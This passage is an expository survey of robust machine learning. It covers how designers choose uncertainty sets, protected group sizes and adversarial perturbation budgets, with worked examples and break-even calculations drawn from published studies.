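Several recent methods let an algorithm choose part of the set. In *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets*, Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues (2025) learn the distance rather than the radius. Their algorithm looks for the set with the lowest worst-case loss among those that contain the true distribution with a required probability.

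The gain comes from not guarding against shifts that do A no harm. In a simple version with 100 logged requests, the estimate of 10% for the tenth type has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The usual symmetric 95% range runs up to 15.9%, where A loses 2.59, but it uses part of its 5% error allowance to rule out low shares of the tenth type, which don't hurt A. A one-sided range with the same coverage stops at 14.9%, where A loses 2.49, so the score is lower and the guarantee is just as strong.

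Letting an algorithm look for the set that makes the worst case look mildest is risky. When Ohnemus and colleagues removed the coverage requirement, the set could shrink until it no longer contained the true distribution. Their algorithm enforces the requirement by resampling the data, but they don't prove that the coverage holds. The user still chooses the required probability, so the method, like coverage itself, doesn't account for the stakes.

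In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) instead trains a neural network to set the radius from recent market conditions. The network widens the set in turbulent periods. In a test on 20 American stocks, the learned radius averaged 24.3, against 35.4 for the best fixed radius. The annual return was slightly lower with the learned radius, 26.3% against 27.5%, and losses on the worst days were about the same.

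Guo aimed for a radius that would cover 90% of forecast errors, but the trained network covered only about 76% because the training objective also rewarded small sets and good returns, which made the radius smaller. When Guo removed the term that rewards coverage, the radius collapsed, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost more than 10% a year. The radius still depends on the weight a person gives each term, but that choice is harder to spot than a radius written in a configuration file.

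Chen and colleagues learn where the adversary may act. When losses have no upper limit, as with errors in predicted house prices, replacing even 1% of cases with arbitrary ones makes the worst-case loss infinite. Their method uses data to find a region that holds most of the probability, keeps the adversary inside it and bounds the contribution from outside separately. With $m$ records set aside for the purpose, the smallest outside share it can certify with confidence $1 - \delta$ is

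$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $\delta$ is now the chance that the certificate is wrong. For 1,000 records and 95% confidence this is about 4.3%. The data settle how small the excluded share can be, but the designer still decides how much to exclude and what fraction of cases the adversary may replace.

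## Deciding how small a group to protect

Some uncertainty sets contain every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population, so the designer chooses the size of the smallest group to protect by setting $\alpha$. Many people outside an engineering team could say whether a model should work well for every group that makes up a fifth of its users, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.2$.

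Formally, $Q$ is such a subpopulation if the nominal distribution is a mixture $P = aQ + (1-a)Q'$ with $a \ge \alpha$. Then no case is more than $1/\alpha$ times as probable under $Q$ as under $P$. The CVaR set has the same cap, so the worst-case loss over these subpopulations is the CVaR. For model A, this is $1 + 1/\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is at least 0.1.

The designer does not have to list the groups to protect. In *Distributionally Robust Survival Analysis*, which is about predicting how long patients survive, Hu and Chen (2022) explain why such a list is hard to write. A model may do worst on people with a particular combination of age, race and gender, and someone has to decide how to divide age into bands. The drawback of not listing groups is that those smaller than $\alpha$ get no guarantee.

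### A radius more cautious than its label

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) wanted to protect such groups without asking users for demographic data. They used a chi-square set of radius $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$ instead of the exact set. The chi-square set is easy to optimise and did better in their tests than sets based on other divergences.

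This radius is large enough to include any group whose share $\alpha$ of the population is at most one half. Let $w$ be the ratio of a case's probability in the group to its probability in the whole population. Since $w$ lies between 0 and $1/\alpha$, $w - 1$ lies between $-1$ and $1/\alpha - 1$. When $\alpha$ is at most one half, $(w-1)^2$ never exceeds $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$, so neither does its average, which is the chi-square distance. The argument fails for larger groups. For example, a group with 80% of users that has no cases in common with the rest is at a distance of 0.25, but the formula gives a radius of 0.0625, which is too small to include the group.

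A tighter radius follows from the fact that $w$ has a mean of 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(w-1)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_P\big[w^2\big] - 1 \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P[w] - 1 = \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

This holds for every $\alpha$. A group that shares no cases with the rest reaches the bound, so no smaller radius would cover all groups.

For $\alpha = 0.2$ the two radii are 16 and 4. By the tighter rule, a radius of 16 covers every group down to 1/17 of the population, so a designer who asks for protection down to 20% gets it down to about 6%. The training formula that Hashimoto and colleagues print protects even smaller groups. It multiplies the root-mean-square loss above a threshold by $\sqrt{2r+1}$, but the correct factor for a chi-square set of radius $r$, as they define the distance, is $\sqrt{r+1}$. Using the printed formula with $\alpha = 0.2$ therefore means training against a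 radius of 32, which covers groups down to 3%. Hu and Chen use the same radius and formula.

| Smallest protected share $\alpha$ | A's worst case, exact set | A's worst case, radius $1/\alpha - 1$ | A's worst case, radius $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 3.5 | 5.67 | 6.5 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 7.20 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 8 | 11 |

Even the tighter chi-square set is stricter than the exact one, because it lets some cases become more than $1/\alpha$ times as common. At a radius of 4, the tenth type can rise to 70% of requests, whereas it can make up at most half of a group containing a fifth of requests. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) proves in general that the loss of the worst group is at most the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$, which is at most the chi-square worst case. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, an engineer comparing A with a model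 that loses 7 on every type would choose A under the exact set and reject it under either chi-square set.

### Groups that shrink when a model serves them badly

Hashimoto and colleagues were worried about the effects of repeated training. People who get poor results from a product tend to leave, and the company then retrains on the users who stayed. A badly served group supplies less data, gets worse results from the next model and shrinks further, so its share of the data depends partly on earlier models.

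They simulated this with two groups of points. One straight boundary classified both groups accurately, but the best boundary for one group classified only half of the other correctly. Each group gained 1,000 new users per round and lost users in proportion to its error rate, and they refitted a logistic regression after every round. The groups started out equal, but with ordinary training, random differences were enough to make one group rapidly lose accuracy after about 300 rounds in most runs. Robust training with $\alpha = 0.2$ kept accuracy at about 80%. Even when the minority made up only 1% of the data, the model classified 75% of the minority's cases correctly, perhaps partly because of the extra caution in the radius.

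They also tested text autocompletion on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They trained five models with each method, varying the share of African-American English from 10% to 90%. Online workers retyped ten tweets with a model's help, rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using it. The team used 1,000 responses to simulate how the two user groups would grow or shrink. Robust training raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 70% to 85%, with a slight drop for the majority. However, the workers were assigned to a dialect rather than recruited from its speakers.

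### Naming the groups in advance

If the designer knows which groups matter, the uncertainty set can contain every mix of those groups and nothing else. A group's size then has no effect on its protection, so the designer chooses which groups to list rather than how small a group to protect. In the bird dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built, the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land count as much as a group with thousands.

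Their third dataset contains pairs of sentences. The model has to classify the second as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither, and words such as "never" bias it towards "contradicts". The table compares ordinary training at standard settings with worst-group training that they stopped early, before the network could memorise the data.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, average accuracy | Ordinary training, worst group | Worst-group training, average accuracy | Worst-group training, worst group |
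|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Celebrity portraits | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The gains have not carried over everywhere. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested such methods on groups of patients and found none that consistently beat ordinary training. More recent work helps explain why.

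One requirement is that losses be comparable across groups. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained speech recognisers on several languages at once, using a standard loss that tends to grow with the length of a recording. Spanish had many long recordings, so the usual algorithm gave it a large weight even though it was among the languages the model recognised best. If one group's loss stays highest throughout training, that group can eventually receive all the weight. *CTC-DRO* compares batches with similar total durations and slows the growth of weights that are already large. This cut the error rate in the worst language by up to 47.1% and the average error rate by up to 32.9%.

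A lower loss also may not improve the results people care about. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), the standard method reduced the average group loss on a text-labelling task but lowered two accuracy scores by 2.11 and 1.35 points. A variant with more stable weights raised both by 1.13 points.

Small groups make testing difficult as well as training. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, limited most of their datasets to 1,000 images, with eight images of the smallest group for training and two for choosing between models. With two images, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They concluded that having so few examples makes model selection unreliable, and that many methods depend on group labels that are often infeasible to collect. Methods that don't use group labels in training may still need them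 to choose a model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for example, uses them to pick the best version of every method it compares.

The groups can be sets of problems rather than people. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* groups mathematics problems by how often the model fails them, and regroups them as the model improves. It uses the worst-group rule to direct training rather than to protect anyone. Giving the hard groups more weight raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 9% to 13% over the standard method, depending on the model's size. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) applies the rule to choosing system prompts, the standing instructions given to language models, and improves the worst quality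 across groups and metrics with almost no change in the average.

### How the partition changes the answer

Suppose an engineer divides the ten types of request into two halves. A's loss is 1 in the first half and $(4 \times 1 + 11)/5 = 3$ in the second, so its worst-group loss ties with B's. A's worst-group loss rises to 6 with five pairs and to 11 with ten single types, while B's is 3 in all three groupings. An engineer who wants to ship A can therefore get a tie by using broad categories.

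A fixed list of groups can also miss failures that are split between them. Suppose model D has a loss of 6 on types five and ten and 1 on the others. Each half then has an average loss of 2, so D appears to treat both halves equally well. But if any half of the requests counts as a group, the worst half contains both bad types and has an average loss of 3. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) describes a medical example, in which the errors of a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin vary far more between groups defined by age and race together than between groups defined by either alone.

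Training with the wrong groups can give worse results than ordinary training, which uses no groups. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found this in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, where they trained 306 models on images and text with many different groupings. They based their set-up on a model that diagnosed disease from chest X-rays more accurately for one sex. Balancing the data by sex had not helped, because the model was relying on chest drains and monitoring wires, which were more common in one sex. The accuracy gap disappeared when researchers balanced the test data for these objects.

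In the experiments, a misleading feature agreed with the correct label in 95% of cases in one group and 80% in the other, but in only 50% of test cases. Any mixture of the two groups has agreement between 80% and 95%, so the test distribution is outside the uncertainty set. Even training for the worst mixture in the set does not prepare the model for it. Mixtures of groups defined by both the feature and the label can reach 50%. Alloula and colleagues conclude that a gap between two groups is not a sufficient reason to train on those groups.

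A designer can at least check whether a result holds under other groupings. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) does this with several combinations of sensitive attributes and finds that its method generally keeps its advantage in the worst group.

### Choosing the share, or finding it from a tolerable loss

Li, Namkoong and Xia suggest setting $\alpha$ to the size of a group the designer already cares about. In the warfarin data, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or older makes up 5%, so $\alpha = 0.05$ protects that group and every other group of its size. If people are reluctant to reveal their membership, Li, Yao and colleagues propose a survey in which each person secretly tosses a coin. The person answers truthfully if it lands tails, and a second toss decides the answer if it lands heads. On average, a quarter of non-members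 and three quarters of members say yes. If 35% of all answers are yes, the group's share is about $2 \times 0.35 - 0.5 = 20\%$, but no single answer reveals whether that person is a member.

The reverse test fixes a tolerable loss and finds the smallest $\alpha$ at which the worst-case loss stays within it. If the tolerable loss is 5, A passes for groups as small as 25% of the population, where $1 + 1/\alpha = 5$, and B passes for groups of any size. If the tolerable loss is 2.9, A passes for groups as small as about 53%, but B fails even for the whole population, so a demanding target can favour the fragile model, as it can in robust satisficing.

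*Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (Jeong and Namkoong, 2020) uses the test to check whether a finding would hold in a different population. In survey data from 2009, enrolment in Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, increased visits to doctors. The average effect was significant at the 99% level, but the effect was not significant in the worst subpopulation containing 80% of respondents. This was a warning that the finding might not last, and over the following decade the average effect did lose its significance as the population changed. Another finding, that Americans are more likely to say the government spends too much on "welfare" than on "assistance to the poor", held in every subpopulation containing at least 20% of respondents.

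Li, Namkoong and Xia computed the worst-case score for four models that identify land use in satellite images. The models had similar accuracy on images from 2002 to 2013, between 59% and 61%, and the one with the lowest average loss looked like the best choice. A different model, based on the image-and-text system CLIP, did best on the worst-case score. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was right 56% of the time, against 51% to 53% for the others. In Africa, the region where all four did worst, it was right 38% of the time, against 31% to 33% for the others.

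The result of a reverse test depends on the attributes that define the groups. If the logs record only which half of the ten types a request belongs to, A's loss is at most 3 in every recorded group, so A meets a limit of 5 at every $\alpha$. A small $\alpha$ also bases the score on little data. With 1,000 records and $\alpha = 0.05$, only the 50 worst records determine the score.

### Fairness between known people

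Suppose the ten types of request come from ten equally large groups of people, and the company knows that these shares will never change. Model A gives one group a loss of 11, and the other nine a loss of 1 instead of the 3 they would have under model B. An engineer who still prefers B is making a judgement about fairness, that the benefit to nine groups does not justify the harm to the tenth. The engineer can't be guarding against uncertainty about the mix, because the mix is known.

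Hashimoto and colleagues connect their method to the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle favours the arrangement that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. They also list objections to the principle, including that it is extremely averse to risk. Suppose a model E has no loss on nine groups and a loss of 3.1 on the tenth. The worst-group rule ranks B above E because B's worst loss is only 3, even though E eliminates the loss on nine groups. The economist John Harsanyi defended an alternative that adds up everyone's welfare but gives less weight to gains for people who are already well off. Averaging squared losses is one way to do this. Like Rawls's principle, it ranks B above A, but it ranks E far above B, because E's average squared loss is about 1 and B's is 9.

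A worst-group formula looks the same whether its purpose is fairness or protection from an uncertain mix. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* treats each set of weights as a possible mix of patients in future use, but it also aims for equal performance across groups. A team should record which of these reasons it has, since better forecasts of the mix cannot settle a disagreement about fairness. (Who should make that judgement is a separate matter.)

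Fairness may also call for a different loss. According to the 2021 comparison on patients, the best achievable result differs between groups when some are harder to predict, which makes "worst" hard to define. A group can have the highest loss even when no model could serve it better. To treat groups fairly, the designer may therefore want to compare each group's loss with the lowest loss achievable for that group. The full loss matters if the aim is to prepare for a change in the mix, because the company will bear all of it when the hard group grows.

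Protecting every group of a given size does not guarantee fairness to any particular group. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using their method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the hard cases it picks out may not match the groups that have suffered historical injustice.

### When errors become the protected group

A method that searches for the worst-served cases will also find mislabelled ones. Suppose 2% of the records have wrong labels and B loses 50 on each of them and 3 on everything else. Its mean loss is 3.94, but its average loss over the worst tenth is

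$$\frac{0.02 \times 50 + 0.08 \times 3}{0.1} = 12.4.$$

The errors make up a fifth of the protected group. In general, if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of records has errors with very high losses, they make up a fraction $\varepsilon/\alpha$ of the protected group. Halving $\alpha$ doubles their share, and at $\alpha = 0.02$ the protected group in this example consists entirely of errors, so a model trained on it would learn wrong answers. The simplest precaution is to keep $\alpha$ well above the error rate, but that leaves smaller groups unprotected.

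Another remedy, used by Li, Namkoong and Xia, is to estimate the average loss for each combination of chosen attributes before looking for the worst subpopulation. If the errors are spread evenly over the ten types of request, every type has an average loss of 3.94, and so does the worst subpopulation at any $\alpha$. The method works less well if the errors are concentrated in one group, for instance because one hospital labels its scans carelessly. It also misses any real group that the attributes do not record.

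Li, Yao and colleagues weight examples by their gradients, which show how each example would change the model. An example gets more weight if its gradient points in a similar direction to that of the worst-served fraction $\alpha$. An example with a high loss but zero gradient gets no weight, because training on it would not help anyone. They also use the gradients to find and remove likely outliers.

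Any such filter may remove a real minority, since requests in a rare dialect can resemble noise when the model was trained on few of them. In 2018 Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether an algorithm can be fair to unknown groups and also resist outliers. A person can often tell minority requests from noise by reading them, and with 1,000 logged requests and $\alpha = 0.1$, the protected group contains only 100 to read.

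## Setting the perturbation budget in adversarial training

The usual perturbation budget for CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 8/255$, lets an attacker change each of the 3,072 colour values in an image by up to about 3% of the brightness range. Papers seldom justify this number, although it determines how much accuracy on ordinary images the designer gives up for protection. A short calculation shows how common attacks would have to be for the protection to be worth the lost accuracy.

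### A search inside an update

Mądry and colleagues solve their training problem, with its maximum inside the average, by alternating two steps. The inner step searches for the worst permitted change to each picture:

1. Start from a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each colour value.
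3. Move every value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than $\varepsilon$ from where it started, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2. For CIFAR-10 they took seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

This search is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses only the sign of each gradient because every value has the same allowance. If the gradients are $g_i$, a change $\delta$ raises the loss by roughly

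$$\sum_i g_i \delta_i \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|,$$

and it reaches this limit when every value moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. With 3,072 values, changes that nobody would notice can add up to a large effect.

The outer step then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, as if they were ordinary training data.

This procedure reflects total caution about changes within the budget and ignores larger ones. It evaluates each picture under the most damaging permitted change, however unlikely anyone is to make that change, but gives no weight to a change of 9/255. The formula also assumes that an attacker alters every picture.

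Trained networks lose accuracy more gradually than the formula suggests as the attack budget grows. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a network trained at 8/255 and attacked it at several other budgets. Its accuracy was 63% at 5/255, 44% at 9/255, 28% at 13/255 and 14% at 17/255.

The protection also depends on how well the inner search finds damaging perturbations, so a large budget doesn't guarantee a robust model. To save computing time, some methods search with a single large step, and the network may learn to resist only that step. One such network in the *SORA* experiments classified 91% of pictures correctly under a one-step attack of 5/255, but only 0.04% under a multi-step attack of the same size. Another method, trained at 16/255, had zero accuracy under a multi-step attack.

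### How 8/255 became the standard

Mądry and colleagues wanted the permitted changes to capture which pictures look alike to people. They set the budget at 8/255 of the brightness range for CIFAR-10 and at 0.3, almost ten times as much, for the handwritten digits of MNIST. They based neither number on an estimate of what attackers do.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. They fixed the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and the similar, 100-class CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. They used thresholds already established in the literature, which are meant to be small enough that the correct label stays the same. A leaderboard needs a common budget to compare models, but it also gives researchers a reason to keep training for that budget.

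By 2026, researchers were citing precedent as a reason for their choice of budget. Teymourian and colleagues explain their use of 8/255 as "similar to all previous works", though they lower it to 3/255 for greyscale images of kidney tissue to avoid changing the correct label. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) labels 2/255 "extreme low", 8/255 "medium" and 32/255 "extreme high", which treats the customary budget as the middle of the scale. *QShield* (2026) chooses a budget for each dataset by weighing how well attacks work against how visible they are. Neither consideration reflects how harmful a wrong answer would be or how often attacks occur.

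The habit extends beyond images. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) write that, to their knowledge, earlier researchers chose perturbation sizes arbitrarily for each dataset. They instead train an ordinary random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) and search for the budget at which attacks remove a tenth of its accuracy. They keep this target low because detection software would probably catch larger perturbations.

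Unlike a raw budget, a 10% target means the same thing for every dataset. But on the larger or more complex datasets, deeper trees reached the target at smaller budgets, so the rule oddly requires protection against smaller changes when the ordinary model is more fragile. The 10% figure is also unrelated to the stakes.

### How common attacks would have to be

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the network that Teymourian and colleagues trained with their own method correctly classifies 79.9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, and 48.6% when an attacker alters every picture. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classifies 95.2% of unaltered pictures. We assume for now that it misclassifies every altered picture.

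Let $p$ be the share of pictures that attackers alter. Write $c_r$ and $a_r$ for the robust network's accuracy on unaltered and altered pictures, and $c_o$ and $a_o$ for the ordinary network's. A risk-neutral designer prefers the robust network if

$$(1-p)\,c_r + p\,a_r \;>\; (1-p)\,c_o + p\,a_o.$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p \;>\; \frac{c_o - c_r}{(c_o - c_r) + (a_r - a_o)} = \frac{15.3}{15.3 + 48.6} \approx 24\%.$$

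So the robust network is the better choice only if attackers alter more than about a quarter of all pictures.

The assumption that the ordinary network always fails under attack has little effect on the break-even share. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with changes of at most 8/255 per colour value and a strict limit on the total change. They fooled it on 93% of the pictures it had classified correctly. An attacker limited only to 8/255 per colour value could make all the same changes, so the network would keep at most about 7% accuracy. That would raise the break-even share from 24% to at most 27%.

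The same calculation works for the other budgets in the *SORA* experiments.

| Training budget | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack | Break-even share of altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.9% | 66.9% | 10% |
| 8/255 | 79.9% | 48.6% | 24% |
| 12/255 | 72.2% | 37.3% | 38% |
| 16/255 | 67.7% | 27.1% | 50% |

The figures in the third column make sense only if each network faced attacks of the size it trained for, so the column does not compare the four networks under the same attack. A network trained at 4/255 could hardly reach 67% under an 8/255 attack when one trained at 8/255 reaches only 49%. The 8/255 network's results at 5/255 and 9/255 also suggest that it would reach about 49% at 8/255, which matches the table.

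We can use the same in-between values to compare networks under the same attack. At 4/255, the network trained at 8/255 should score about 66%, compared with 67% for the network trained at 4/255, and it is eight points worse on unaltered pictures. A designer who expects attacks of up to 4/255 should therefore train at 4/255, however common the attacks are. At 16/255, the network trained at 8/255 should score about 18%, compared with 27% for the network trained at 16/255. Training at 16/255 instead of 8/255 gains nine points under this attack but loses twelve on unaltered pictures, so it improves overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 57% of pictures at that strength.

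Choosing between two methods with the same budget can also imply a belief about how often attacks occur. The ATAS method, trained at 8/255, reaches 87.3% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 41.9% under attack. Preferring the *SORA* network to this one makes sense only for someone who expects attackers to alter more than 52% of pictures. A ranking by accuracy under attack puts the *SORA* network first regardless of how often attacks are expected.

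### The same budget on different data

*VanillaBench* compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same or similar design, and its averages show how much the break-even share depends on the data. The table again assumes that ordinary models always fail under attack. The budget in the second row limits the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of squared changes) instead of the change to each value.

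| Benchmark and budget | Average accuracy lost on unaltered pictures | Average accuracy under attack | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 7.6 points | 53.4% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 overall | 3.5 points | 76.4% | 4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 17.5 points | 32.1% | 35% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 8.5 points | 46.7% | 15% |

A budget of 8/255 must face nearly three times as many attacks on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10 to be worthwhile. A designer who copies this budget from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 makes a much more pessimistic assumption about attacks, probably without noticing.

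Better training has made robust networks worth using at lower rates of attack. Mądry and colleagues' robust network was 87.3% accurate on unaltered pictures and 45.8% accurate under attack, so it breaks even with an ordinary network when attackers alter about 15% of pictures. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* is 93.6% accurate on unaltered pictures and, according to RobustBench, 73.1% accurate under the strongest known attack. It breaks even with an ordinary network that is 96% accurate when attackers alter about 3% of pictures, and with the best ordinary classifier, at 99.5%, when they alter 7% to 8%. The model builds on a very large network that learned from 300 million extra synthetic images, so part of the improvement comes from using more computing.

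### Unequal costs and unknown frequencies

So far every mistake has cost the same. Suppose a mistake on an altered picture costs $k$ times as much as one on an unaltered picture. The condition becomes

$$p \;>\; \frac{c_o - c_r}{(c_o - c_r) + k\,(a_r - a_o)}.$$

At a door with face recognition, a mistake under attack may let in an intruder, while an ordinary mistake makes an employee try again. If a mistake under attack is 10 times as bad as an ordinary one ($k = 10$), the break-even share for the *SORA* network at 8/255 drops from 24% to 3%. If an ordinary mistake is twice as bad as one under attack, the share rises from 24% to 39%.

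*VanillaBench* compares a two-point loss in clean accuracy to an acceptable insurance premium and warns that a ten-point loss may make a model unusable. Whether a loss is worth accepting also depends on how likely attacks are and how much accuracy robust training recovers under attack. If errors on clean and attacked inputs are equally harmful and robust training adds 50 points of accuracy under attack, a two-point loss is worthwhile when more than about 4% of inputs are attacked, and a ten-point loss when more than about 17% are.

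A designer who ships the robust network need not believe that attackers alter 24% of pictures. Suppose the evidence puts the share anywhere between 5% and 40%. A risk-neutral designer who treats every value in that range as equally likely uses the midpoint, 22.5%, and chooses the ordinary network, with an expected accuracy of 73.8% against 72.9%. A designer who looks at the worst case plans for 40%, where the robust network has 67% and the ordinary one 57%. The two designers have the same evidence but different attitudes to ambiguity. (The share may also depend on the model, since attackers have less reason to target one that resists them.)

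### Budgets that change the right answer

If the budget is too large, an attacker can change what a picture shows. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can move every pixel value by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. They used this to question an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7.

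The problem can start at much smaller budgets. Suppose two pictures with different labels differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ in every pixel value. The picture halfway between them is within $\varepsilon$ of both, so an attacker can change either one into the halfway picture. Because a classifier gives that picture a single label, it must be wrong for at least one of the originals. More data or a larger network cannot remove this error, because the training problem requires two different labels for the same picture.

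A network can also become too insensitive and ignore changes that matter. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues made small changes to images that altered the correct label according to human judges, but robust models kept their original predictions. A test that compares predictions only with the original labels counts these failures as successes, so someone has to look at the altered images to find them.

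Another symptom is a ceiling on accuracy under attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) predicted that, as models and datasets grow, robustness on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90% for the 8/255 budget. A small study in the paper estimated that people would level off near 90% too, because some attacks produced pictures that no longer matched their labels. The best models are still well below that level, so invalid pictures explain only part of their errors. But a designer who requires 100% accuracy at 8/255 is requiring the model to mislabel some pictures.

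The safe budget depends on the data. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* uses 4/255 as its main budget and finds slightly lower test accuracy at 8/255, because a larger budget leaves fewer features a model can rely on. In a scan, a faint texture may be the sign of disease. Researchers in 2026 still train at 16/255 and 32/255 to study how networks respond, but results at those budgets may be weak evidence of useful protection unless people have checked the labels.

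### Attacks outside the chosen norm

A norm is a way of measuring the size of a change. With a budget of 8/255 for every value, an attacker can make a total change of

$$3072 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 96,$$

where 1 is the change from black to full brightness in a single value. The same attacker may not change even one value by 0.04. A small sticker or a slight rotation can therefore lie far outside the uncertainty set, even if it looks harmless and is easy to make.

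Limiting the total change instead leaves open how the attacker spreads it over the picture. Shirian and colleagues point out that closeness in a norm is not the same as looking alike. They added a cap on how much any single value may change and lowered it step by step. Against ordinary models, attacks under caps of at most 32/255 kept a median of 97% of their success, because the attackers spread the change over more values.

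Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in use. The natural check is to test a model on unforeseen attacks, meaning attacks its designers did not train against. A model that has only learned to resist changes bounded in one norm will score well on the benchmark but much worse on this test.

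Training against norm-bounded perturbations can still help with other kinds. On a RobustBench leaderboard for common corruptions such as noise and blur, an ordinary model has 94.8% accuracy on clean pictures and 73.5% on corrupted ones. A model trained at 8/255 has 91.1% on clean pictures and 81.8% on corrupted ones, although it also learned from extra data. At these accuracies, the robust model makes fewer mistakes when more than about 31% of pictures are corrupted. However, Croce and colleagues found that many robust models were worse at detecting pictures unlike anything in their training data.

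A designer can also enlarge the uncertainty set by training against several kinds of perturbation at once. In 2020 Croce and colleagues listed adversarial patches, combinations of norms and unseen perturbations as candidates for future leaderboards. The robust models compared in *VanillaBench* (2026) still come from four benchmarks that each use a single norm. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) had already questioned the most common of these benchmarks.

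### Paying for rare perturbations

Adversarial training may reduce accuracy on ordinary images to guard against a change that almost never occurs. This has probably happened if the model loses several points of accuracy on clean data but gains little under the disturbances that occur in use, such as dust on a lens.

Robey and colleagues proposed a middle course in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), which requires a model to withstand most changes within the budget instead of all of them. The designer chooses a distribution of changes $\delta$ and a tolerance $\rho$, the fraction of changes that training may ignore. The training problem is

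$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\min\big\{t : \Pr_{\delta}\big(\ell(\theta; x+\delta, y) > t\big) \le \rho\big\}\Big].$$

For each picture, the bracketed expression is the value-at-risk of the loss over random changes. At $\rho = 0$ it is the worst-case loss, ignoring changes with zero probability, and it falls as $\rho$ grows.

We can see the effect on the choice between models A and B by replacing the ten types of request with ten equally likely changes to one picture. With $\rho = 0.05$, the tenth change is too common to ignore, so training selects B, as worst-case training does. With $\rho = 0.1$, the tenth change can be ignored, so training selects A.

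Value-at-risk is hard to minimize, so Robey and colleagues train with CVaR, which is never smaller and so makes training more cautious than the chosen tolerance suggests. With $\rho = 0.1$, CVaR still counts the tenth change in full, so the designer gets B after all.

This approach suits disturbances that occur at random. An attacker, however, searches for the rare changes that cause failure. Mądry and colleagues found that their search produced changes with considerably higher losses than random changes within the same budget. A model could therefore withstand 99.9% of random changes and still fail against PGD on most images. The designer has to decide whether the changes will occur at random or come from an attacker, and no value of $\rho$ above zero is safe against an attacker who searches well.

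The worst-case formula was still the usual starting point in 2025 and 2026. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) starts from it and warns that the lost accuracy may seriously delay practical use. The paper describes several attempts to soften the formula. TRADES, a widely used method, separates ordinary mistakes from those that arise because a picture lies close to the boundary between two classes, and balances the two. Another method gives difficult pictures a smaller budget. Wang and Liu add a term that makes the network's response grow steadily with the size of the change, instead of suppressing the response altogether. All three methods still search for the harmful change, so unlike probabilistic robustness, they guard against it even if it is rare.

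## Setting the attacker's budget in red-teaming and worst-case evaluations

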